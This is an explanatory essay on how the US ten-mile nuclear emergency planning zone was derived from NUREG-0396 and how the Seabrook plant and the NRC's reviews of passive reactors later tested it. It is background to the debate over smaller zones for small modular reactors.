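# Smaller emergency planning zones for small modular reactors

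## What an emergency planning zone is and why it reaches ten miles

An emergency planning zone (EPZ) is the area around a nuclear power plant where officials plan in advance how to protect residents in an accident. Large US power reactors have two. One extends about ten miles and is meant to protect people during the hours or days when a cloud of radioactive material, the plume, could pass over them. The other extends about fifty miles and is meant to protect them from contaminated milk, crops and water. Debates about the size of "the zone" are nearly always about the ten-mile one.

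A task force from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed both distances in *Planning Basis for the Development of State and Local Government Radiological Emergency* (Collins, Grimes and Galpin, 1978), usually called NUREG-0396. The NRC wrote the distances into its rules in 1980, and the industry still uses the report's reasoning. A paper from the Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association, lists consistency with NUREG-0396's philosophy among the objectives of a method for choosing which earthquake to assume when sizing a zone (NEI, 2026).

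The ten-mile distance is in dispute because of small modular reactors (SMRs). The NRC's *Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors and Other New Technologies* (2023), a rule with new planning requirements for SMRs, defines a small water-cooled reactor as one that produces up to 1,000 megawatts of heat. Large plants produce up to three or four times that. SMR developers argue that accidents at their plants would be so rare, so small and so slow that the zone could end at the plant's fence, with no offsite radiological plan, and the NRC has largely agreed. The 1978 task force gave very different weight to the likelihood, size and speed of an accident.

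### Inside the zone

The NRC requires the plant's own plan and the plans of the governments around it to meet 16 planning standards. A plant operator that declares an emergency must notify state and local authorities within 15 minutes. The alerting system, which includes sirens, must be able to reach the public throughout the zone within about 15 minutes once officials decide to use it. Traffic engineers estimate how long each part of the zone would take to evacuate in good and bad weather, and the operator updates these estimates after each census. The estimates help officials decide whether people should leave or stay indoors. If a release may begin in three hours, for example, a two-hour estimate favours leaving, while a seven-hour estimate may favour staying indoors. Every two years, plant staff, police, county emergency managers and state radiation officials practise responding to a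 simulated accident, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) evaluates the offsite part of the exercise.

Most of this planning exists to save time. Collins and colleagues estimated that a release could start anywhere from half an hour to a day after the first failure, and that the plume would take another one to four hours to travel ten miles. So officials base their first decisions on conditions inside the plant, without waiting for radiation readings in the field. Under New Hampshire's procedures for the Seabrook plant in the 1980s, which were typical, officials would already consider closing the beaches at an "alert", the second-lowest of four emergency classes. At a "general emergency", the highest, they would recommend that the nearest towns evacuate at once.

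The emergency planning zone is the area covered by emergency plans, but an actual response would probably start in only part of it, near the plant and downwind. The task force of Collins and colleagues mostly wanted organisation: agreed roles, working communications, monitoring equipment, trained emergency workers, and authorities who would know in advance what they were going to do. It ruled out new fallout shelters, stockpiles of protective equipment for the public, special radiological medical services and any role for residents in the drills.

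### Frequency, consequence and dose

Engineers sort safety measures into prevention, which makes an accident less likely, and mitigation, which limits the harm once one has begun. A diesel generator that keeps the cooling pumps running when the grid fails is prevention. The containment, the heavy building around the reactor, is mitigation, and so is an evacuation plan. Defence in depth is the principle of using several independent layers of protection so that safety does not rest on any one of them. The offsite emergency plan is the outermost layer and depends most on people who do not work for the plant.

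Analysts estimate how well prevention works with probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). They list the events that could start an accident, then estimate the chance that each safety system fails in turn. Multiplying the frequency of a starting event by the chances of the failures that follow gives the frequency of one accident sequence. In one sequence at Surry, a plant in Virginia, grid power fails, onsite power fails too, and nobody restores either within about three hours. Adding up the frequencies of all the sequences that end in serious fuel damage gives the core damage frequency, the estimated number of such accidents per reactor per year.

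The NRC's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first comprehensive assessment of this kind for commercial plants. It put the chance of a core melt at about 5 in 100,000 per reactor per year. Such estimates are uncertain. Sholly, Beyea and Thompson (1988), in *Commonwealth of Massachusetts Testimony of Steven C. Sholly on the Technical Basis*, collected several for the Surry plant alone. The Reactor Safety Study's median was 5 in 100,000, the sum of its twelve leading accident sequences was 12 in 100,000, and a draft NRC reanalysis of 1987 gave 2.6 in 100,000. The final version of that reanalysis, the NRC's *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), covers five plants and presents core damage frequency as a probability distribution because nobody can calculate it with certainty.

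The calculation covers both how often accidents happen and the doses they would cause. The dose estimate begins with the source term, which is the amount, type and timing of the radioactive material that escapes. Weather spreads and dilutes the material, and people receive a dose from the passing cloud, from material on the ground and from the air they breathe. The United States measures dose in rem. One rem equals 10 millisieverts, roughly what an average American receives from natural sources in three years. Early illness starts at about 50 rem, and serious early injury at about 200.

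A Protective Action Guide is the projected dose, meaning the dose someone would receive if nobody took protective action, at which the EPA advises officials to shelter or evacuate people. In 1978 the range was 1 to 5 rem to the whole body, or 5 to 25 rem to the thyroid gland, which concentrates radioactive iodine. The NRC's *NRR/NSIR Observations on NuScale's Proposed RAI Responses on the NuScale Emergency Planning* (2021), a set of staff slides, gives the present range as 1 to 5 rem over four days. The EPA told officials to act at the lower figure unless local constraints made that impractical, and never to wait beyond the higher one.

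Collins and colleagues stressed that these guides are triggers for action. They do not define an acceptable dose, and a plan does not fail just because someone receives a higher one. This distinction is easy to lose because the NRC's 2023 rule uses the bottom of the range, 1 rem over 96 hours, to decide how far a small reactor's zone must extend.

### How the task force chose its basis

Before 1978 nobody had set a firm distance for offsite planning. The NRC's siting rules required each plant to have a "low population zone" in which protective measures would be feasible, and Hastie testified to the Senate that its radius was about three miles. In guidance issued in 1974, the NRC told state and local planners to prepare for accidents up to the worst "design-basis" accident, the most severe one that a plant's safety systems must be able to handle. The Reactor Safety Study then described core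 melts far more severe than that. State officials did not know how to interpret these findings, and in 1976 the Conference of (State) Radiation Control Program Directors asked the NRC to specify the most severe accident for which they should plan.

The task force declined to choose a single accident as the basis for planning, because accidents would differ in kind and severity. The options ranged from planning for no accident, on the grounds that a serious release was so unlikely, to planning for the worst one physically possible. The task force instead considered four principles for deciding how far planning should extend.

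The task force did not base emergency planning on risk, the probability of an accident multiplied by its consequences. Using risk would have let planners compare reactors with other dangers, but no one used quantified risk to plan for floods or fires. The task force would also have had to decide how much risk was acceptable, which it considered outside its remit.

Basing plans on probability alone would have meant choosing a likelihood below which no plan was worthwhile. The same objections applied to this approach. Severe reactor accidents were also much less likely than many natural disasters. About two hurricanes a year struck the Atlantic coastal states hard enough to need an emergency response, and individual states had between 0.1 and 4 severe tornadoes a year. Severe reactor accidents were at least a hundred times less likely. Society accepted much more probable disasters of similar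 size without planning specifically for them. Collins and colleagues concluded that radiological planning was "a matter of prudence rather than necessity", and that it was based on public perceptions of the hazard and on what could be done about it.

Cost-effectiveness, measured as money spent per health effect avoided, proved unworkable because the data were inadequate. The cost of a plan was hard to isolate when general emergency plans already existed, and without an actual accident there was no good way to value the harm a plan would prevent.

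The remaining option was to base the zones on the consequences of a spectrum of accidents. This meant considering the effects of each kind of accident at each distance, how quickly they would occur, and which radioactive materials would cause them. Planners could use this information directly, and it would produce similar zones from state to state. The task force adopted this approach, "tempered by probability considerations".

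The qualifier is loose, and people have argued about it ever since. Advocates of smaller zones can correctly say that the task force always meant very unlikely accidents to count for less, and opponents can correctly answer that it considered a probability threshold and rejected it. NuScale, an SMR developer, later made the qualifier much more precise by excluding from the calculation any accident sequence whose estimated yearly frequency falls below a cut-off.

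The task force could have based each plant's zone on its existing low population zone, whose size depends mainly on the plant's engineered safety features, with better features allowing a smaller zone. Collins and colleagues rejected this because some or all of those features have failed in a severe accident, so a boundary that assumes they work would be meaningless. They recommended a uniform distance for all reactors cooled by ordinary water. By this reasoning, better safety equipment does not justify reducing offsite planning.

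### Thirty percent at ten miles

The best-known evidence in NUREG-0396 is a chart showing the chance of receiving more than 1, 5, 50 and 200 rem at each distance from the plant. It assumes that a person takes no protective action and that the plume travels in a straight line. Collins and colleagues built the chart from the accident releases in the Reactor Safety Study and described it as covering both main types of US reactor. Sholly and colleagues traced the underlying results to one plant, Surry, and cited a Brookhaven National Laboratory finding that the curves had been interpolated between calculated points.

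Each probability on the chart is the chance of the dose given that the core has already melted. For doses at the level of the Protective Action Guides, 1 to 5 rem, the chance is about 70 percent at two miles, 40 percent at five miles and 30 percent at ten. (Sholly and colleagues give 40 percent for ten miles, which is the five-mile figure.) For 50 and 200 rem, Collins and colleagues printed only curves on logarithmic scales, with no percentages for ten miles. They said only that the probability of large doses drops off "substantially" at about ten miles.

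The chart supports a ten-mile zone more strongly for very large doses than for the Protective Action Guides. The danger of very large doses falls off at roughly ten miles. The risk of exceeding the Protective Action Guides has no similar drop there, and in three of ten core melts, sheltering or evacuation would still be warranted beyond the boundary.

Multiplying the conditional chance by the frequency of core melts gives a yearly chance. The table does this for the Reactor Safety Study's melt frequency and for a hypothetical reactor whose core melts a hundred times less often but releases the same material when it does.

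| Distance | Chance of exceeding the guides, given a melt | Yearly chance, one melt per 20,000 reactor-years | Yearly chance, one melt per 2 million reactor-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 miles | 70% | 1 in 29,000 | 1 in 2.9 million |
| 5 miles | 40% | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 5 million |
| 10 miles | 30% | 1 in 67,000 | 1 in 6.7 million |

The second column is the same for both reactors because melts are rarer at the safer plant, but their consequences are the same. Someone ten miles downwind of a melt at either plant has a 30 percent chance of needing to shelter or leave.

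Other improvements do move the curve. When a molten core sinks through the containment floor, doses above the guides stay almost entirely within ten miles, so nearly all of the 30 percent must come from melts in which the containment fails and vents to the air. A containment that failed less often or a core that held less radioactive material would lower the curve. Better prevention could even raise it, because a design that eliminated mostly the milder melts would make melts less frequent overall but increase the chance that a melt, if it happened, would cause a large release.

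Because the task force assumed that the core had already melted, its 30 percent figure would hold even if the true melt frequency were five times higher or lower than the Reactor Safety Study estimated. That frequency was the study's weakest number. A review group had already criticised the uncertainty in the study's frequencies, as Collins and colleagues acknowledged. The 30 percent does depend on the relative likelihood of large and small releases after a melt. Collins and colleagues considered the study the best available source for this, but granted that its two plants were a limited guide to any particular site.

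The task force used yearly figures for perspective. American reactors were about to accumulate 500 reactor-years of operation, and the task force put the chance of an accident exceeding the guides outside the zones over that period at about one percent. For a state with ten reactors nearby, the chance was about one in 6,000 a year. These estimates helped persuade the task force that ten miles was reasonable and that it need not plan in detail for thirty, but it did not turn them into a formula.

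### A different test for each size of accident

The task force settled on ten miles by checking the distance against three groups of accidents, using different standards for different groups.

For design-basis accidents it asked whether doses would exceed the Protective Action Guides outside the zone. The reference case was a large break in the cooling system, with deliberately harsh assumptions. All of the core's noble gases and half of its radioactive iodine enter the containment, which holds but leaks, and the weather disperses the plume worse than it would 95 percent of the time. The siting rules allow at most 25 rem to the whole body and 300 rem to the thyroid over two hours at the edge of the plant's exclusion area. Beyond that edge, dose in such weather falls roughly with distance to the power of 1.5:

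D(r) = D₀ × (r / r₀)^−1.5

D₀ is the dose at the edge and r₀ is the distance from the reactor to the edge. With r₀ at one mile, a plant at the siting limits would give a whole-body dose of 0.8 rem at ten miles, below the lower guide. The thyroid dose would be 9.6 rem, above the lower guide of 5 but below the upper one of 25.

The doses calculated for real plants were lower than the limits. Collins and colleagues gathered the safety analyses for 129 reactor units and found a median whole-body dose at ten miles of about a tenth of a rem, with very few above half a rem. Thyroid doses were typically about 4 rem. Beyond ten miles, no site exceeded the upper guides, and over 70 percent of plants also stayed within the lower ones.

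The task force also considered less severe core melts, mainly melt-through cases, which release thousands of curies (a unit of radioactivity). It found that doses from these accidents would generally not exceed even the strictest guide beyond about ten miles.

The worst core melts, in which pressure or a steam explosion bursts the containment, could release hundreds of millions of curies. Doses would probably exceed the guides at very large distances, so the guides cannot be used to draw a boundary for these accidents. The task force instead considered whether planning within ten miles would substantially reduce early deaths and injuries. It relied on a calculation from Sandia Laboratories, a federal research centre, which simulated a severe release under 91 weather sequences over an evenly spread population of 100 people per square mile. The calculation compared seven responses, from doing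 nothing to evacuating after one hour.

Most early deaths occurred within about ten miles, and early injuries somewhat further out. Evacuation that began within an hour brought both close to zero at any distance. Inside five miles, prompt evacuation worked better than sheltering. From five to ten miles the difference was less clear, and sheltering in a good basement and then relocating quickly could work as well. Beyond ten miles, neither the choice between evacuation and sheltering nor the speed of either had much effect on early deaths and injuries.

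This last finding is probably the best argument in NUREG-0396 for choosing ten miles. Advance planning mainly makes the response faster, and past ten miles a faster response makes little difference. But the calculation counts only early harm. In the Seabrook proceeding, Beyea judged that delayed outcomes, especially cancer, account for most of the risk from all but the largest melt releases, and there is no particular reason to think a ten-mile zone is the right size for preventing those.

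### Ten miles as a base for going further

The task force thought it inappropriate to write specific plans for the most severe and least likely core melts. Officials would instead expand the plans made for smaller accidents, with federal help, and improvise beyond the boundary. Two years later NRC and FEMA's *Criteria for Preparation and Evaluation of Radiological Emergency Response Plans and Preparedness* (1980), the handbook for judging plans, gave four reasons for ten miles. Three restate the tests for design-basis accidents, for most core melts and for the worst melts. The fourth, as Sholly and colleagues reproduce it, is that "detailed planning within 10 miles would provide a substantial base for expansion" of the response if necessary.

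The fourth reason is a judgement, not supported by a chart, that organisations that have rehearsed a ten-mile evacuation will manage an improvised twenty-mile one better than those that have rehearsed nothing. This is plausible, and it makes shrinking a zone a more serious decision, because a plan that ends at the site fence leaves no offsite radiological plan to expand.

Collins and colleagues accepted in NUREG-0396, from experience with chemical releases and dam failures, that emergency services would reduce the public's exposure "even without planning". The case for relying on all-hazards planning, the general preparation that communities make for any disaster, starts from this concession. The task force thought it reasonable that planning would reduce exposure somewhat further, but found the amount difficult to express in numbers or words. How much further planning reduces exposure is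 still the main factual question in the dispute over zone size.

### The 1980 rule

On 28 March 1979, three months after the report appeared, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, and state officials had to improvise advice about who should leave. In October the NRC endorsed the ten- and fifty-mile zones. It described its policy as conservative emergency planning "in addition to the conservatism inherent in the defense-in-depth philosophy", meaning that offsite plans would add to the plant's own safety margins. It issued the final rule on 19 August 1980.

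The rule fixed a plume zone of about ten miles and an ingestion zone, for food and water, of about fifty. Local officials could adjust the exact shape to population, terrain, roads and the boundaries of towns and counties. The ingestion zone reaches fifty miles partly because cows concentrate iodine in their milk. For the same concentration in the air, an infant's thyroid could receive roughly 300 times as large a dose from milk as from breathing. The distance also depends heavily on the dose chosen to trigger protective action. Under the federal guideline then in force, 10 rem to the thyroid, 25 miles would have been enough. The task force expected the authorities to recommend action at about 1.5 rem, so it doubled the distance.

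The distances are in a footnote to Appendix E of the NRC's reactor licensing rules. The footnote still refers readers to NUREG-0396, according to the copy on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal regulations, checked in August 2026. It also lets the NRC set the size of the zones case by case for gas-cooled reactors and for any power reactor authorised to produce less than 250 megawatts of heat. Surry, the source of the dose curves, produced 2,441 megawatts.

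NRC staff used the exception early, accepting a plume zone of about five miles for small water-cooled reactors and for Fort St. Vrain, a gas-cooled plant in Colorado. They did so because these plants held less radioactive material and would take longer to release it in many accidents. The 1980 rule also left research reactors to individual judgement because of their lower potential hazard, and these got even smaller zones. Guidance for research reactors of up to 50 megawatts puts the edge of the zone between the reactor building and 800 metres beyond it.

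## Early attempts to shrink the zone: Seabrook and the passive reactors of the 1990s

The three power plants with five-mile zones were Fort St. Vrain (842 megawatts of heat), Big Rock Point in Michigan (240), and La Crosse in Wisconsin (165). Big Rock Point and La Crosse fell below the 1980 rule's 250-megawatt limit. Fort St. Vrain was far above it but qualified because helium gas cooled its core. Because the NRC justified these zones on the grounds that releases would be small or slow, it did not need to estimate how often accidents would happen.

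By a rough calculation, a five-mile zone is justified if a plant would release no more than about a third as much as a large plant. If dose falls with distance to the power of 1.5, a release of that size gives the same dose at five miles that the full release gives at ten. A large plant produces around 3,400 megawatts of heat, and a reactor's stock of short-lived radioactive material grows roughly in line with its power. Fort St. Vrain therefore held about a quarter of a large plant's stock, Big Rock Point about a fourteenth and La Crosse about a twentieth. All three qualified by this measure, even if the same fraction of the core escaped as at a large plant.

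In the mid-1980s the owners of two full-size plants asked for emergency planning zones smaller than five miles. Their cores held as much radioactive material as those of other large plants, so the owners argued that it was much less likely to escape.

### One mile at Seabrook

The Seabrook reactor, on the New Hampshire coast, is about as powerful as any in the country. Its lead owner, Public Service Company of New Hampshire (PSNH), could not get an operating licence without an adequate evacuation plan. The Christian Science Monitor reported in November 1989 (*Seabrook Clears Another Hurdle to Start-up*) that as many as 70,000 people crowded the nearby beaches in summer. The staff of Massachusetts governor Michael Dukakis had concluded that a safe evacuation was impossible and refused to draft a plan. The Massachusetts border is more than a mile from the reactor, so the state would not have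 needed a plan under a one-mile zone.

PSNH's consultants, Pickard, Lowe and Garrick, finished a full PRA of the plant in December 1983. NRC staff and their contractors thought it "extremely comprehensive", especially in identifying events that could start an accident. The consultants then wrote two shorter studies on emergency planning. The first, in December 1985, used new source terms from an industry research programme. The second, in April 1986, returned to the source terms of the Reactor Safety Study, with some changes, to find out how much of the improvement came from the plant itself and from better modelling of accidents.

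PSNH sent the second study to the NRC on 21 July 1986. Thomas Novak, who ran the licensing division that coordinated the review, summarised it in a memo to Harold Denton, the head of reactor regulation. The NRC filed the memo behind an unrelated note about valves, Denton (1986), *Deficient Operator Actions Following Dual Function Valve Failures*. The consultants had concluded that a one-mile evacuation zone at Seabrook would protect the public at least as well as a ten-mile zone protected people around the plants in the Reactor Safety Study. They used three tests:

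- They compared the risk of early death for people living within a mile, assuming no immediate protective action, with the safety goal that the NRC was then proposing.
- They compared early deaths at Seabrook with a one-mile evacuation to early deaths in the Reactor Safety Study with a 25-mile evacuation.
- They compared the risk of receiving 1, 5, 50 and 200 rem at various distances from Seabrook with the NUREG-0396 figures for ten miles.

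The last test is the closest to the approach of the 1978 task force, which had asked whether planning would reduce the doses people received, whatever the risk at other plants. The other two measure whether people near Seabrook would be as safe with a small zone as people elsewhere were with a large one. A plant can pass the consultants' tests even if a ten-mile plan would still save lives there, because the tests count the plant's extra safety as a substitute for a larger plan. PSNH's position is that every plan could save some lives if officials made it large enough, so planners need a stopping point, and equal protection is a reasonable one.

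Novak told Denton that the estimated core melt frequency at Seabrook was somewhat higher than in the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, because the consultants had counted component failures and linked failures more completely. But the estimated share of melts in which the containment failed early, or in which radioactive material bypassed it, was more than 300 times smaller. Most of that difference came from credit for the strength of the containment.

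PSNH proposed to rely on containment in place of evacuation, which replaced one form of mitigation with another rather than offering better prevention in exchange for less planning. This made its case harder to dismiss on the task force's terms, because a containment that fails 300 times less often changes the task force's dose curves, while a lower melt frequency does not. The whole case therefore depended on whether the factor of 300 was right.

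### What Brookhaven could not confirm

Brookhaven National Laboratory had already examined the plant's containment failure modes and source terms for the NRC in *A Review of the Seabrook Station Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Khatib-Rahbar, Agrawal and colleagues, 1985). In August 1986 the laboratory offered to review the new study in three months. Its engineers would recheck the accident frequencies, build their own computer model of the containment and rerun the dose calculations where necessary. They would pay particular attention to releases that bypass the containment, because a strong containment gives no protection against them.

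One such path runs through the pipes that connect the reactor's high-pressure cooling system to low-pressure equipment outside the containment. Valves separate the two. If the valves fail, high-pressure reactor water can burst the weaker pipes and drain outside the building, so the same failure melts the core and opens a route for the release. PSNH's consultants attributed part of Seabrook's improvement to a more realistic treatment of this accident. NRC staff noticed that the consultants had used data from pairs of valves in series to represent a single valve, which looked "highly optimistic" because a pair leaks less often than one valve.

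Radioactive material could also escape through the steam generators, where thousands of thin tubes carry hot reactor water past the water that makes steam for the turbine. If the core melts while the system is still at high pressure, hot gases can weaken the tubes, and a burst tube lets radioactive material into the steam lines that lead out of the containment. An October 1986 outline of Brookhaven's report, kept by the NRC, has one section on this accident and another on accidents during shutdown and refuelling.

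Brookhaven delivered a draft on 5 December 1986, about five weeks late. Benaraya (1987), in *Comments Pertinent to BNL Report*, set out the NRC staff's reaction, which was mostly irritation at a "hastily prepared" draft that reached few definite conclusions. Brookhaven's reviewers wrote in the preface that they could not validate any of the risk profiles or accident frequencies, but Benaraya thought the laboratory knew enough to be more decisive. He also complained that the reviewers had made so many pessimistic assumptions that readers would "treat bounds as probable". He suggested they consider whether a fivefold change in the melt frequency would alter any conclusion about Seabrook. That was a fair point, since PSNH's case did not depend on the melt frequency.

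The staff and Brookhaven disagreed most clearly about the steam generator tubes. Brookhaven's reviewers put the probability that tubes would burst in a high-pressure melt between 0.01 and 0.3. Benaraya thought the most likely value was close to zero. He also objected that the range measured an expert's uncertainty about the physics rather than a real probability, since the outcome would be much the same in every high-pressure melt, with the tubes either surviving or tending to burst.

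He wanted the number taken out of the risk calculation, but his point also makes the one-mile zone harder to defend. A 1 percent chance of tube failure looks small, but it is an average over experts' beliefs. Residents of Newburyport would live near a plant whose containment either works in these accidents or regularly fails, and no one would know which until the core melted.

Even the low end of the range would have mattered. In the 1978 chart, 30 percent of melts led to doses above the Protective Action Guides ten miles away, a rough proxy for the share in which the containment fails or is bypassed. Dividing that share by 300 gives about one melt in a thousand. If tubes burst in 1 percent of melts, bypass would be ten times more common than that, and if they burst in 30 percent, the advantage would disappear. This overstates the effect, because only some melts happen at high pressure, but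 it shows that one disputed pathway could outweigh the strength of the containment.

The staff had not finished their own review when they passed on Brookhaven's report, and their position was "not finalized", according to the NRC's catalogue entry for the report, *Technical Evaluation of EPZ Sensitivity Study for Seabrook* (2020).

### The licensing board's ruling

The NRC does not normally let anyone challenge a regulation during a licensing case. A party can ask the licensing board, a panel of three administrative judges, to send a waiver request to the NRC's commissioners, but must first make a *prima facie* case. In the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (1987), the Seabrook board defined this as evidence that "would cause reasonable minds to inquire further", a lower standard than the "substantial showing" another board had required. The Seabrook board knew that the staff's final studies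 would probably not arrive before late 1987, and gave all parties until 27 February to add to their responses.

PSNH did not meet even this standard. Thompson (1997), in *Results of Evaluation of Emergency Planning for Evolutionary and Advanced Reactors*, quotes the board's finding that in several areas PSNH had not presented "full and complete results sufficient to inspire confidence" that its request deserved further consideration "at this time". Benaraya's comments suggest that these areas included accidents during shutdown and most ways of bypassing the containment, which he noted PSNH's study had not examined in depth.

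The board found that the analysis was incomplete. It did not find that the containment was weaker than PSNH claimed, or that a strong containment could never justify a smaller zone, so the ruling is weak evidence about how large Seabrook's zone should have been. A better analysis might have reached the commissioners, who would then have had to decide whether ten miles was a minimum for every large reactor.

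The timing was also poor for PSNH. The Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986, the same month the consultants' second study was dated, and Soviet authorities evacuated everyone within 30 kilometres (almost nineteen miles). PSNH could fairly say that the accident showed how much a containment matters, since Chernobyl had none like those at American plants, but people living near Seabrook saw how far a release could travel. The commissioners told NRC staff to brief the governors' offices in Massachusetts and New Hampshire on the implications of Chernobyl. In December New Hampshire's members of Congress wrote to Lando Zech, the NRC chairman, to oppose any cut in the ten-mile zone and to ask for "leadership beyond the site boundary".

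Within the NRC, the question had always concerned more than Seabrook. Themis Speis, a senior official, sent Novak a decision chart before the technical review began. He wanted to know whether Seabrook differed significantly from other plants of its type with large, strong containments. If it did not, an exemption for Seabrook alone would be hard to justify, and PSNH would have to show an immediate need or, in the chart's words, "give up!" The NRC was already considering changes to its zone rules, and an industry group had made its own proposal. Novak decided that Speis was raising legal and policy matters and went ahead with the technical review.

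The other request came from the owner of Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, which asked in 1985 to cut the plant's zone from ten miles to two. Thompson reports that the NRC staff replied in April 1988 that they could not consider the request while the agency was studying severe accidents.

The NRC also denied three petitions for rules that would have extended the zone or set it plant by plant. It relied on its decision about Shoreham, a plant on Long Island, where it had described the safety margin of the ten-mile radius as "qualitatively found adequate as a matter of judgment". This position was consistent, but it left both sides without a clear way to change the distance. If ten miles came from judgment, a calculation for one plant could not easily show that the distance was too long or too short.

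The NRC kept the ten-mile zone but changed its rules so that a utility could write the emergency plan for a state that refused to, and PSNH got its licence by that route. On 25 January 1991 a federal appeals court upheld the NRC's decision to give the full-power licence immediate effect (Cordes 1991, *Litigation Report 1991-02*). *Seabrook Station*, published by the present owner, NextEra Energy Resources, lists 17 communities in New Hampshire and six in Massachusetts inside the zone.

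### Safer designs and the same ten miles

PSNH had asked for an exception for one existing plant. In the 1990s the question became whether a new generation of reactors should have smaller zones by rule. In SECY-93-092, an April 1993 paper to the commissioners, NRC staff asked whether reactors with "passive" safety features should have smaller zones and lighter requirements. Passive features cool the core with gravity, natural circulation and stored water, and need few or no pumps. The paper covered a small sodium-cooled reactor called PRISM, a modular gas-cooled reactor, a Swedish water-cooled design and a Canadian design cooled by heavy water.

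The staff proposed no change for the time being. They promised to settle the question by the time designers applied for certification, the NRC's approval of a standard design, so that designers would know whether to consider emergency planning in their designs. In July the commissioners agreed that a decision was premature but told the staff to stay open to simplifying the requirements for reactors "designed with greater safety margins" and to propose criteria for doing so. They also asked the staff to link the work to new research on source terms, to avoid "unnecessary conservatism".

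By February 1995 none of the most unusual reactors was heading for certification and the staff did not have enough data on them, so they turned to four designs under review, all cooled by ordinary water. Two were improved versions of existing plants, the System 80+ and the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor. The other two, Westinghouse's AP600 and General Electric's Simplified Boiling Water Reactor, used passive cooling. These were large reactors with conventional fuel, so their cores held the same mixture of radioactive materials as existing plants. The study no longer included the gas-cooled reactor, which might have released less radioactive material or released it more slowly.

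In January 1997, Thompson, then the acting head of the NRC staff, reported the outcome to the commissioners in SECY-97-020. The staff had evaluated the four designs against the three tests of 1978, and Brookhaven had done the core melt calculations.

| Accidents | Result for the new designs | Zone the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Design-basis accidents | Doses stay below the Protective Action Guides beyond about 2 miles | About 2 miles |
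| Less severe core melts | The chance of more than 1 rem falls sharply at about 10 miles | About 10 miles |
| Most severe core melts | The chance of more than 200 rem falls sharply at about 10 miles | About 10 miles |

Only the first of the three rows would have justified a smaller zone. Thompson concluded that "rigid application" of the 1978 criteria gave no reason to change the requirements. Severe accidents at the new reactors would have had consequences similar to those at existing ones.

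Thompson agreed that severe accidents were less likely in the new designs. These much safer reactors still got the same result because their designers had mostly improved prevention, which the core melt tests, like the 1978 dose curves, do not take into account.

The staff also judged that the new designs' slower releases did not justify relaxing the rules on notification. At existing plants a release could begin 30 minutes after operators recognised a severe accident, and in the new designs the earliest release came after about an hour and a half. The staff considered the extra hour too small to matter for the rules. The two 15-minute limits on notification total half an hour, so in the fastest accident at an existing plant the sirens would sound as the release began. At a new plant people would have an hour's warning, enough for many of those closest to the plant to leave. They would have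 that hour only if notification were still prompt, so the slower release supports keeping the sirens more than removing them.

The nuclear industry had already offered other ways to measure safety. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the utilities' research body, proposed three criteria:

- No accident sequence should bypass the containment or break it.
- The dose half a mile from the reactor should stay below 1 rem for about 24 hours, with the containment intact.
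- Sequences that would exceed 1 rem at the site boundary in 24 hours should have a core damage frequency below 1 in 100,000 a year and a cumulative frequency below 1 in a million.

The designer of the System 80+ used the same approach and calculated a boundary dose below the guides for a severe melt with a leaking but intact containment. Thompson commented that EPRI's criteria did not help anyone choose the size of a zone or the accidents to plan for. The criteria described a plant so safe that it would need little or no offsite planning. They also assumed that the containment would stay intact, which Brookhaven had been unable to confirm for Seabrook.

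The Nuclear Energy Institute proposed replacing the ten-mile zone with two areas. Officials would plan much as before in an inner "response area", and in a wider "awareness area" they would expect effects to be small and slow to develop. The response area would end at the distance where nobody would receive more than 1 rem within about a day after the "maximum credible accident". The 1978 task force had declined to base planning on one chosen accident in this way. "Credible" also implies a frequency below which an accident does not count, but the institute did not specify that frequency.

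### Three questions the staff left open

Thompson acknowledged that the zone might shrink if planners left out accident sequences that were very unlikely or that a design feature would prevent. He listed three issues that the NRC would have to address first, and said that they would require "significant expenditure of staff resources".

He wanted the NRC to decide "the probability level, if any, below which accidents will not be considered". This number is decisive, because a high enough cut-off would exclude the severe melts and leave only the first row of the table. Some cut-off seems reasonable, since no one plans for every physically possible disaster, and the 1978 task force had chosen not to plan in detail for the worst melts. But the task force had not set a number, and probability estimates are least reliable for the rarest accidents. Thompson noted the "large degree of uncertainty"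 in the NRC's 1990 reanalysis of five plants.

Whether analysts apply the cut-off to each accident sequence or to the total matters as much as the cut-off's value. Suppose a reactor has 20 severe accident sequences, each with a frequency of 1 in 20 million a year, for a total of 1 in a million a year. A cut-off of 1 in 10 million a year would exclude all 20 if analysts applied it to each sequence, and the plant would seem to have no severe accidents. Applied to the total, the same cut-off would exclude none of them. An analyst can also divide one sequence into several less frequent ones that fall below the cut-off. EPRI's limit on cumulative frequency would have prevented this, although EPRI did not intend it for sizing zones.

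The NRC would also have to decide whether "increased safety in one level of the defense-in-depth framework" could justify lower requirements in another. In a PRA it clearly could, because risk is the frequency of a melt, multiplied by the chance that the containment fails, multiplied by the harm that follows. If melts become ten times less frequent and the harm doubles because nobody planned an evacuation, the risk is still five times lower. On this view, a developer who builds a safer reactor deserves some relief from other requirements, and a regulator who gives none removes one reason to build it.

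The objection is that defence in depth exists because that multiplication might be wrong. The formula includes only the failures that analysts thought of, and it is most misleading when one cause disables several layers at once. At Seabrook, the consultants' estimate of the melt frequency went up when they counted linked failures more completely. Thompson cited the NRC's 1986 safety goal policy, in which emergency response was "mandated to provide additional defense-in-depth protection" for people living near a plant. The policy requires this layer but does not specify how extensive it should be, and a developer could argue that general emergency planning would be enough. The staff did not try to settle this.

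The last issue was whether federal, state and local emergency agencies would accept the change. They would lose the plans, training and exercises but would still have to respond if an accident's effects crossed the boundary. Thompson did not say whether they should have a veto or only be consulted. Seabrook had shown that a state could obstruct a plan it thought unworkable, and that the NRC could then let the utility write one instead. Conversely, with a smaller zone, a state that wanted to keep a radiological plan might have to pay for it without help from the plant, and nobody would test whether it worked.

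The industry had not petitioned for a change, although the Nuclear Energy Institute had told the NRC's safety advisory committee in November 1996 that it might. Thompson wrote that the staff would do no more work on the issues until the industry petitioned. He allowed that a reactor whose accidents had smaller consequences, or whose releases came later or contained different materials, might justify lighter requirements under the existing approach. A small reactor could make this argument, as Big Rock Point and La Crosse had, without any frequency cut-off, provided its releases were small.

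Small modular reactors raised the questions about cut-offs and defence in depth again, and in 2015 the NRC decided to write a new rule for these reactors. In the history that introduces the rule, the NRC says that its staff in 1997 found the existing basis appropriate and consistent with defence in depth, but it does not mention the three issues.

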